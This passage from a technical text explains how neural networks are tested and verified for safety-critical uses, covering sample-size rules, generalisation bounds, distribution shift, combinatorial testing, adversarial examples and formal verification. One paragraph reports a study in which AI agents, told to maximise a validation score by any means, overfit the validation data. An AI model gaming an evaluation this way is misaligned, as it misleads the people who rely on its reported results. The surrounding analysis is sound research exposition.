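With random testing, the engineers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of including even one person on crutches. To show that the failure rate within the class is below 1 percent, they would need 300 tests on its members without a failure, which would take about 3 million random images. Deliberately photographing 300 people on crutches would take far less work, but someone has to think of the class first. The 3/n rule also works within the class, as long as the photographs are a fair sample of it.

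Random tests are much better at revealing the combined effect of many rare classes than the effect of any one of them. The 800 combinations missing from the obstacle classifier's training data make up 2 percent of driving, so 3,000 random tests would contain about 60 images of them. At the 30 percent error rate assumed earlier, the network would get about 18 of those wrong. The engineers would notice a problem, even though an average missing combination has a 93 percent chance of not appearing in the test.

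### Failure rates too low to test

Under this rule, demonstrating a failure rate of at most p takes about 3/p tests without a failure. Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 tests, which is feasible for many systems. Aviation engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

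Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered getting around it by having separate teams write several versions of the program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes, and checking for joint failures that rare would again take billions of hours. Three neural networks trained on the same photographs would have the same problem.

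In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that for a person who starts without strong beliefs about the failure rate, t hours without a failure justify only about a 50 percent chance of another t hours without one. Anyone who is confident of a billion safe hours after observing a few thousand is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. Those beliefs might be reasonable, but they need their own justification.

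Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

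Strictly speaking, each change to the software restarts the count, because the miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Engineers can argue that an update was harmless, but they need evidence other than those miles. They can also count more common events, such as near misses, and estimate how often those turn into deaths. This replaces a long test with an assumption about how common events relate to rare ones, as do attempts to forecast rare language-model behaviour.

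### Estimating how much remains unseen

Engineers can also use random tests to estimate how likely the next input is to belong to a class the tests missed. Suppose they sort 3,000 random images by obstacle, weather, light and road surface, and 60 combinations appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next image shows a new combination is 60/3,000, or 2 percent. Alan Turing devised the method during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

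To see why it works, let p_i be the probability of combination i. After n images, the expected total probability of all combinations still unseen is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

The expected number of combinations that appear exactly once is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives the first sum with exponent n − 1 instead of n. For 3,000 images the difference is negligible.

An engineer can use the estimate to decide whether to ignore the unseen combinations. Even if the network fails on all of them, they add only about 2 percentage points to the generalisation error. If that is tolerable, the engineer doesn't need to find out what they are. It would not be tolerable for braking, and the estimate doesn't help to identify which unseen combinations are dangerous.

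Like combination coverage, the estimate depends on how finely the engineers describe the images. If they sorted images by their exact pixels, every image would appear once and the estimate would be 100 percent. That would be correct, because the next photograph would almost certainly be new.

A low estimate can also mislead. If there are only a few large classes and one rare one, quite possibly no class will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be zero even though the rare class exists.

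### Choosing between networks with one test

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the network. Suppose engineers train 20 networks, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, and keep one that passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Each network has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

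The engineers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent among the 20 networks. Each network then has to pass a test that a bad network would pass only 0.25 percent of the time, which raises the limit from 3/n to 6/n. The correction grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even 20 million candidates would raise the limit only to about 20/n.

In practice, people use the last result to decide what to try next, which makes it hard to count the candidates. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless engineers control the process carefully. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied this problem with AI agents that searched for good models on eight data sets. After each attempt, an agent received a single bit instead of a score. The bit showed whether the new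 model was better than the best so far.

This limits the number of candidate models. With 50 attempts, the seventh improvement can happen in about 14 million ways, so it can produce at most 14 million models. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin of error on a model's accuracy is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The agents' models were at least as good as those of agents who saw full scores.

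The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on data the agents had never used. A fresh agent given only a short description of the method could not reproduce these gains. When the search was honest, a description of 32 tokens (fragments of text) was mostly enough to reproduce the result. A result that depends on quirks of the test data takes more information to describe. The same idea can produce a guarantee from the training data.

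### A bound from the training data

Training is also a search for a function that does well on a fixed set of examples, but it has far more candidates. Suppose a network can compute any function in a finite set H, and training finds one that gives the right output on all m training examples, which are drawn independently from the operating distribution. Condurache derives a limit on the function's error in three steps.

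1. Take a single function in H whose error is greater than ε. It is right on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and right on all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| functions with an error that large, where |H| is the number of functions in the set. The probability that at least one of them is right on every example is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, |H| × e^(−εm).
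3. Set this equal to a small number δ, the chance of being misled, and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any function in H that fits all the examples has

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

If H contains only one function and δ is 0.05, this bound reduces to the 3/n rule. The extra term, ln|H|, accounts for choosing the function after looking at the data.

The error bound is low for small problems. For example, there are only 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs that are each 0 or 1. If training finds one that fits 1,000 random examples, its error is below 0.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorem, which concerns only inputs outside the training data. The bound covers the average error over all inputs, and after 1,000 random draws, most of the inputs that occur often are already in the training data. The function can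 still be wrong on an input that was never drawn.

A neural network with a million parameters, or weights, stored at 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the bound on the error rate is 22 million divided by 60,000, or about 370, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would require more than two billion examples.

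Networks of this size have long done well on held-out tests after training on 60,000 examples, so a useless bound doesn't mean that the network is bad. Performance on new inputs must depend more on something about the function that training finds than on the number of functions it could have found.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced each label with a random one. Standard image networks still learned to reproduce every label. On new images they were right about 10 percent of the time, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same kind of network was right on 86 to 89 percent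 of the test images.

Both runs used the same set of possible functions and the same number of examples, and both fit the training data perfectly, so the finite-class bound is identical for both. The bound has to hold for the run with random labels, where the error on new inputs is 90 percent, so it can't be below 90 percent for the other run either. The same objection applies to any bound that depends only on the size or flexibility of the network.

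Random labels are an extreme case, but networks can memorise correct labels too. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs of house numbers with an added penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of images of the same digit. The networks still got nearly 100 percent of the training images right, but their accuracy on new images fell towards chance. So even with correct labels, a perfect training score is by itself weak evidence that a network will do well on new images.

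### Bounds that reward short descriptions

The finite-class bound splits δ, the allowed chance that the bound fails, equally among the functions. Engineers can instead give a larger share to functions they consider more plausible, as long as they set the shares before training. For example, they can choose a code that describes each function as a string of bits, with shorter strings for simpler functions. A function with an L-bit description then gets a share of 2^(−L) × δ. If no string in the code is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ.

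For a function that may also make some mistakes on the training data, the resulting bound is

error ≤ training error + √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The guarantee now depends on how short a description of the trained network can be, rather than on its number of weights. The table gives the added margin for 60,000 examples and 95 percent confidence.

| Description of the trained network | Bits | Margin added to the training error |
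| --- | --- | --- |
| A million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 1,360 percentage points |
| One kilobyte | 8,000 | 21.5 percentage points |
| 100 bytes | 800 | 6.8 percentage points |

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to a network with random noise in its weights. The engineers choose a distribution over the weights before they see the data, and training produces another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two measures how far training has moved the distribution, and a larger divergence gives a looser bound. If a network works well when its weights are accurate to only one digit, the other digits don't add to the divergence.

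These methods have produced useful bounds since 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy proved an upper bound of about 17 percent on the error of a noisy network that classified handwritten digits. Its measured error was about 2.5 percent. However, most such bounds apply only to a noisy or compressed version of the network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that the original may behave differently. Their example is a bound for the language model LLaMA 2 that applies to a version with its weights rounded to 2 bits.

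Two methods from 2026 apply to the unmodified network. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler second model that has a good bound on its error rate, then count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled images. The original network can be wrong only where the second model is wrong or the two disagree, so adding the two rates gives an upper limit on the original network's error rate. For a network with a measured error of 5.8 percent on CIFAR-10, they obtained a limit of 17.4 percent.

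Göring and colleagues also use a second classifier, which gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Their best limit on the same data set was 12.4 percent for a network with a measured error of 4.3 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the limit was 44.6 percent and the measured error 19.4 percent.

An ordinary held-out test gives a much better limit than any of these. A network that makes 584 mistakes on 10,000 random test images has a true error rate below 6.4 percent, with 99 percent confidence. Bazinet and colleagues used the same confidence level for their limit of 17.4 percent, and even that limit came from a second model trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also concede that a standard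 test bound would be tighter than theirs, but defend their method as a way to explain why models generalise. An engineer with enough spare labelled images should probably use them as a test.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 11 nats. A good model has a loss of about 2 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 14 percent.

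Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, worked out how much higher the loss could be on new tokens than on the training tokens. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. If each weight takes 3 bits, the description costs 3/20 of a bit per training token, or about 1/9 of a nat in their rounding. In their worked example, four terms make up the gap:

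- 1.2 nats for the length of the description, which is 1/9 times the 11 nats of random guessing
- 0.47 nats for mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, so that no single token can cause an unlimited loss
- 0.1 nats for rounding the weights
- 0.03 nats for the variation in loss between tokens

The total is about 1.8 nats, so the loss on new tokens is at most about 3.8 nats. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 percent for the right token, which is far worse than the 14 percent on the training data but about a thousand times better than guessing.

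*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description by recording how a model learned instead of what its weights are. A student model generates many batches of text. A teacher model trained on real text selects one, and the student trains on it. Anyone who has the untrained student and the list of selections can repeat the process and get exactly the same model. A selection takes few bits to record when the student and teacher already agree, so the list stays short even if the model is large.

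This reduced the number of bits per weight to about 1, which would shrink the gap in Finzi and colleagues' formula from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues also found that the number of bits per weight falls as models grow, so their bound improves with size. However, a company that wanted a bound for an existing model would have to train a student to imitate it, and the bound would apply only to the student.

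A more serious limitation for unfamiliar inputs is that both bounds cover only a new choice of the next token after a passage from the training data, not new passages. To cover new documents, this kind of bound has to count each document as a single example, but Finzi and colleagues note that modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Earlier work obtained such document-level bounds only by compressing models so severely that their performance collapsed.

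Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained a guarantee for whole new problems by considering only the last stage of training. They further trained an existing model with 4 billion weights on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The description then needs to cover only the changes to the existing model. They first trained a strong version without regard to its size, then trained a highly compressed version to imitate it.

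The compressed version's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's guaranteed accuracy. In three of the four subjects, which had about 450,000 problems each, the limited number of problems accounted for 7 to 8 points of the gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy. By the formula, less than a kilobyte was therefore enough to describe what the compressed version had learned.

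The argument holds only if the original model was fixed without reference to these problems. That is hard to guarantee, because many of the problems come from public data sets that the model may have been trained on earlier. Zhu and colleagues also state that their bounds fail if the new problems come from a different source, unless someone has labelled examples from it.

### When the source changes

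Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound that allows for distribution shift. Let S be the old source, T the new one, and h the trained network, which computes one of the functions in a set H. Then

error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½d(S, T) + λ

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of h on S | How often the network is wrong on the old source | Labelled inputs from S |
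| ½d(S, T) | The largest change, between S and T, in how often any two functions in H disagree | Unlabelled inputs from S and T |
| λ | The lowest combined error on S and T that any single function in H can achieve | Labelled inputs from S and T |

The proof compares the network with h*, the function that achieves λ. On the new source, T, the network can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½d(S, T) more often than on S, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The network's error on T is therefore at most its error on S plus ½d(S, T) plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the two sources.

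If the obstacle classifier is wrong on 0.5 percent of images in its home town, the distance term for a new town is 3 percent, and λ is 1 percent, then the error in the new town is at most 4.5 percent. The engineers can measure the home-town error with a held-out test and estimate the distance term from unlabelled photographs of both towns, but they can't measure λ without labels from the new town.

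Unlabelled images, however many, cannot show that λ is large. Suppose both towns look the same and have the same traffic, but electric scooter riders count as pedestrians under the home town's rules and as cyclists under the new town's. The distance term is zero because the images have the same distribution. But if 5 percent of the images show scooter riders, every function is wrong on those images in one town or the other, so λ is at least 5 percent.

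The distance term can also make the bound useless. A large network can compute so many functions that some pair of them will agree on nearly all summer images and disagree on nearly all winter images. The distance between summer and winter is then close to 1, even if the classifier works well in snow. The theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating an error rate.

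### Predicting performance from the context

Engineers can get a more useful number under the stronger assumption that the network's error within each kind of scene stays the same and only the frequencies of the scenes change. They can then measure the error for each kind of scene and average the results, weighted by the new frequencies. The earlier estimate of 1.1 percent for the obstacle classifier was such an average.

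O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, tested this approach on a network that detects pedestrians. They measured its performance on 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road scenes from across the United States. Then they looked for the scene features most informative about whether the network would miss a pedestrian.

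More features describe a scene better but leave more combinations without test images. Three features gave the most accurate predictions: the brightness of the image in ten steps, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and whether the scene was a city street, a residential street or a highway. Together they define 60 contexts. O'Brien and colleagues assumed that the network would miss every pedestrian in an untested context.

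The other 70,000 images in the collection provided four new settings, with small and large groups of people by day and by night. The network's recall, the share of pedestrians it detected, ranged from 47 to 87 percent in these settings. The predicted recall was within 2.5 percentage points of the actual recall for pedestrians off the road and mostly within 5 points for those in it. The exception was large groups in the road at night, for which the collection had only one image.

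All the predictions for pedestrians in the road were too low, which is safer than being too high. The test images contained 11,169 pedestrians off the road but only 484 in it, so more of the contexts in the road were untested and counted as failures. The 484 were spread over 30 contexts, an average of about 16 each. Even if the network detected all 16 pedestrians in a context, the statistical upper limit on its miss rate there would be 17 percent.

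The predictions were worse on two data sets recorded with other cameras, where they were off by about 10 percentage points. They were too low for JAAD, a collection of videos from North America and Europe, and too high for Cityscapes, which contains images from German cities. Overestimates like the one for Cityscapes are dangerous because they make the network look safer than it is. Brightness, scene type and position on the road evidently left out something that mattered, such as the camera or its mounting, so the error within a context changed.

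Later researchers have tried to predict a network's accuracy on a new source from its own outputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs above it equals the network's accuracy on them. They then predict that accuracy on the new source will equal the share of new inputs above the same threshold. They found this two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their experiments, but also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift without further assumptions.

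Engineers can avoid most of these assumptions by labeling a few inputs from the new source. With 400 randomly chosen pedestrians from German cities, they could estimate the recall there to within 5 percentage points, half the error of the prediction from context. They would have to repeat this as conditions change. Condurache recommends collecting data throughout a system's life when its surroundings vary a lot, and using the inputs it handles badly in the next round of training. Engineers still need a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

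## Testing or proving a whole class of inputs at once

Testing a random sample of inputs bounds the average failure rate but reveals little about a rare class. Engineers can also check a whole class at once, either by testing a few representative members or by proving that every member gets an acceptable output. Both methods come from conventional software and depend on how the engineers define the class.

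### One test for each class

Suppose a ticket machine charges €5 to passengers under 18 and €10 to everyone else. It accepts ages from 0 to 120, so it has 121 possible inputs. A tester would usually divide them into two classes, 0 to 17 and 18 to 120, and try one age from each, a method called equivalence partitioning. Many testers would also try 17 and 18, because programmers often get a boundary wrong by one. This takes two to four tests instead of 121.

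It relies on an assumption that Gaudel (1995), in *Testing can be formal, too*, calls a uniformity hypothesis. For a program P, a requirement R and a class of inputs D, the hypothesis is:

if P meets R for one input in D, then P meets R for every input in D

The idea of testing a whole class of inputs at once goes back at least to 1975, when Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that a properly structured test can demonstrate that a program has no errors. However, the theorem is useful in practice only if someone can show that the test is reliable. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) called a class "revealing" if its inputs either all succeed or all fail.

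Gaudel's version makes the trade-off between tests and assumptions explicit. A tester can try every input and assume very little about the program, or assume the program is correct and run no tests. Practical testing lies between these extremes, so Gaudel argues that a set of tests should always be presented with its hypotheses. For example, the earlier test on 500 lorries is incomplete without the assumption about colour.

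Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, object that testers rarely know whether the hypothesis holds. Their example is a program that classifies a triangle as equilateral, isosceles or scalene from the lengths of its sides. A program that correctly reports "equilateral" for 5, 5, 5 could still fail for 200, 200, 200. For instance, it might check that two sides together are longer than the third, but store their sum in 8 bits, where 400 becomes 144, which is less than the third side. To rule out all such failures, the tester has to prove that the program answers correctly for every equilateral triangle, and that proof makes the test unnecessary.

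Without such a proof, dividing the inputs may not even help to find failures. Suppose a program fails on 1 percent of all inputs, and a tester divides the inputs into 100 equally common classes and tries one random input from each. If the failures are spread evenly over the classes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, the same as with 100 random tests. If the program fails on a tenth of the inputs in each of ten classes and on none in the others, the chance is 65 percent. It reaches 100 percent only if the program fails on every input in one class.

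Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing is most valuable when testers draw narrow classes around failures they expect. They also call it the only way to find catastrophic failures too rare for random tests to catch. The earlier case of people on crutches fits this, although the 300 photographs were still a sample, and nobody assumed that one person could represent all the others.

### Code and weights

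A tester can support the uniformity hypothesis for the ticket machine by reading its program, which contains a line such as "if age < 18 then price = 5, else price = 10". Ages 3 and 12 take the same branch, and the program doesn't use the age again, so if the price is correct for one age, it is also correct for the other.

Reading a neural network's code gives no such support. The code multiplies and adds in the same way for every image, and the network's weights determine how it tells a lorry from a deer. A single test image therefore executes practically every line. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have executed, but *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that such measures may not apply to neural networks.

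Many networks do contain something like branches. A common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The network computes a single linear formula for all inputs that switch the same ReLUs on and off. One could treat each on-off pattern as a class, but a network with only 300 ReLUs has 2^300 (about 10^90) conceivable patterns. Even if most never occur, there are usually far too many to test. The label can also change within a pattern, because the formula gives different scores for different inputs. Patterns also rarely match a description an engineer would recognise, such as "lorries in rain".

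Researchers have nevertheless tried to measure tests by the neurons they activate. One tool, DeepCT, keeps a table of combinations of neuron activity and generates inputs to fill the gaps, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). But *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about images, cites a later evaluation in which tests with higher neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects.

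In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) studied obstacle detection for freight trains that run without a driver or other staff, on tracks that people can walk onto. They mathematically analysed the layers of an image network to divide all possible input images into equivalence classes. They then used these classes to design a statistical test that estimates the probability of the remaining errors and gives an upper confidence limit. Sampling in this way is safer than relying on a single image to represent each class.

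But the classes group images by how the network processes them, not by which label they should have. A person crouching between the rails could end up in the same class as a bush if the network processes the two images similarly. Engineers still need correctly labelled images of both, in realistic proportions.

Peleska and colleagues also calculated the risk for a complete detector with three two-channel subsystems. If the three subsystems disagree, the train goes into a safe state. For trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, they estimated less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, even with cameras alone. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when there is fog in front of all the cameras.

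### Adversarial examples

The uniformity hypothesis can fail even when all members of a class look identical to a person. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change the label a network gave a photograph by altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that near this photograph, changing any one number by 1 would raise or lower the score for "lorry" by 0.1. An attacker changes every number by 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.1 / 255, or about 1.2. If another label's score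 was less than 1.2 behind, the network no longer reports a lorry.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by about 0.02, so a tester could add random speckle to the photograph thousands of times without seeing a wrong label. Passing those tests would be good evidence that the network handles random speckle, but very weak evidence that it handles every image within one brightness level of the photograph.

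Researchers have since made networks much more robust, mainly by looking for harmful changes during training and teaching the network to resist them. The most demanding measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any change up to a given size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained with current methods of this kind. The table shows the figures for the narrower of the two networks in each setting.

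| Photographs | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 2 levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 8 levels out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 categories | 1 level out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The certified figures are lower limits, because the proofs can take too long. In the first row, the tool still had no result for 6.6 percent of the images after 1,000 seconds each, so the true figure could be as high as 72.6 percent. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy. In the previous section, a network without these guarantees was right on almost 96 percent of CIFAR-10 test images.

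Networks usually have higher accuracy against actual attacks than their certified accuracy. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard collection of attacks with changes of up to 8 levels. But surviving those attacks doesn't prove that a network would survive a stronger one, and several published defences have failed when somebody designed a better attack.

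Most networks have no such training. Engineers writing a safety argument for the obstacle classifier can therefore assume that colour or a little camera noise is harmless in ordinary driving if random tests support this, but not if somebody might choose the noise on purpose.

### Testing combinations of a few factors

Testers often divide the inputs by several factors at once, which multiplies the number of classes. For the obstacle classifier, 10 obstacle types, 6 kinds of weather, 4 light levels and 5 road surfaces give 1,200 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every combination of values within each small group of factors, usually each pair, instead of every combination of all four.

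The number of pairs of values is much smaller than 1,200:

(10 × 6) + (10 × 4) + (10 × 5) + (6 × 4) + (6 × 5) + (4 × 5) = 224

A test with a deer in fog on an unlit cobbled road at night covers six pairs of conditions, such as deer with fog and fog with cobbles. But each test covers only one pair of obstacle type and weather, and there are 60 such pairs, so the engineers need at least 60 tests to cover them all.

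Sixty tests are also enough. We can number the obstacle types from 0 to 9, the weathers from 0 to 5, the surfaces from 0 to 4 and the light levels from 0 to 3, then create one test for each combination of type and weather. Its surface number is the remainder when type + weather is divided by 5, and its light number is the remainder when 3 × type + weather is divided by 4. These 60 tests contain all 224 pairs. A set of tests that contains every pair is called a covering array, and programs can generate them for larger problems.

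The method works for conventional software because most faults involve few factors. *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused failures in a variety of software. A typical fault might appear only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six factors. Several studies found that tests covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

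This pattern makes sense for code that people write. Programmers rarely write conditions that depend on more than a few variables, so reaching a faulty branch rarely requires more than a few variables to have particular values.

The savings are greatest when there are many factors. For n factors with v values each, NIST gives the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors as proportional to v^t × log n. Going from 20 factors to 40 therefore adds only about 23 percent more tests, but doubling the number of values per factor quadruples the tests needed to cover pairs. The obstacle classifier has only four factors. Covering every three-factor combination would take at least 300 tests, and following the advice to cover at least four-way combinations would save nothing, because it would mean testing all 1,200 combinations.

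Nobody seems to have shown that the same pattern holds for neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few interacting factors, and that earlier methods for deep learning used it to generate varied inputs, not to predict how the factors interact. There is also no obvious reason to expect the pattern. A network has no separate line of code for deer in fog. Every factor changes many pixels, and all the pixels feed into the same sums. Fog, darkness and cobbles might each lower the score for "deer" too little to change the label, but together lower it enough that the network reports "fallen branch".

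To find out, researchers need to test every combination and then check what a smaller set would have missed. *M³-Test* does this for changes to images and questions, using a complete library of joint changes as the reference. Its definition of a factor also shows that "pairwise" can mean different things. Suppose there are five kinds of change to the image and five to the question, each at three strengths. If the testers treat each combination of kind and strength as one value, there are two factors with 15 values each, and covering all pairs takes 225 tests. If they treat kind and strength as separate factors, the minimum falls to 25. Both sets cover every pair, but the smaller one can miss failures that appear only when a particular strong blur is combined with a particular strong rewording.

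Each test also relies on the uniformity hypothesis. In ordinary software, a test with altitude 0 and volume 2.0 may well stand for all volumes below 2.2. For a network, one correct photograph of a deer in fog shows little about the next one, since a network that fails on a tenth of such photographs would still pass a single-photograph test nine times out of ten. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 percent for each of the 60 tests would take 300 photographs per test without a failure, or 18,000 in total. That is far fewer than the 360,000 needed for all 1,200 combinations, but experiments would have to show whether the results carry over to the other 1,140.

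### Computing limits on the output

Formal verification does not need the uniformity hypothesis, because it calculates what the network can do for every input in a range. The European Space Agency's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) contrasts this with random simulations of spacecraft, which check only a finite set of points.

A very small network shows how the calculation works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one ReLU:

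y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5 × x1

Suppose x1 can be anything from 0 to 1 and x2 anything from 0.2 to 0.5, and the requirement is that y stays below 0.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the smallest and largest possible values through each step:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so its output lies between 0 and 0.8.
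3. −0.5 × x1 lies between −0.5 and 0.
4. The sum, y, therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.8.

This is a valid guarantee for infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't prove the requirement. The requirement does hold, because the true range of y is −0.25 to 0.3. The upper limit of 0.8 is too high because interval arithmetic doesn't account for x1 appearing twice. It combines a ReLU output of 0.8, which requires x1 to be 1, with a value of 0 for the other term, which requires x1 to be 0.

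One remedy is to split the range of x1 and repeat the calculation for each piece. Splitting it into halves lowers the upper limit to 0.55, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 0.425, which proves the requirement.

The verifier can also split the ReLU into its two cases. If x1 is less than x2, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is −0.5 × x1. Since x1 is then below 0.5, y lies between −0.25 and 0. If x1 is at least x2, the ReLU has no effect and y is 0.5 × x1 − x2. Here x1 is at least 0.2, so interval arithmetic gives −0.4 to 0.3. The upper limit is now exact. The lower limit also becomes exact if the verifier keeps the constraint that x1 is at least x2. In that case, 0.5 × x1 − x2 is at least −0.5 × x2, which is never below −0.25.

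| Method | Guaranteed range of y |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic on the whole range | −0.5 to 0.8 |
| x1 split into two halves | −0.5 to 0.55 |
| x1 split into four quarters | −0.375 to 0.425 |
| Two cases for the ReLU, each with interval arithmetic | −0.4 to 0.3 |
| Two cases for the ReLU, keeping the condition x1 ≥ x2 | −0.25 to 0.3 |

Splitting every ReLU soon becomes impossible, because each one can double the number of cases. Current tools therefore begin by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −0.5 and 0.8, the ReLU's output is never above the line 0.615 × (z + 0.5), with the slope rounded to three digits, and never below the line 0.5 × z. Substituting x1 − x2 for z puts both appearances of x1 in the same expression. The lower limit becomes 0.5 × (x1 − x2) − 0.5 × x1, which simplifies to −0.5 × x2. In this example, the two lines give the exact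 range, −0.25 to 0.3, without splitting.

In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer. The tools adjust the slopes of the lines to get the tightest limits, and split a range or a ReLU only where the limits are still too loose to decide. This strategy, called branch and bound, usually avoids checking most of the cases, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially.

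### From aircraft collisions to image networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration on networks of practical interest, those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and produces a score for each of five turn advisories. The system recommends the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties the paper checks is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

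These properties have become a standard test for verification tools. Checking four of them on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each, gives 186 problems. The original calculations took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three of the tools solved all 186, many in a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47, though a violation doesn't necessarily mean that aircraft would collide.

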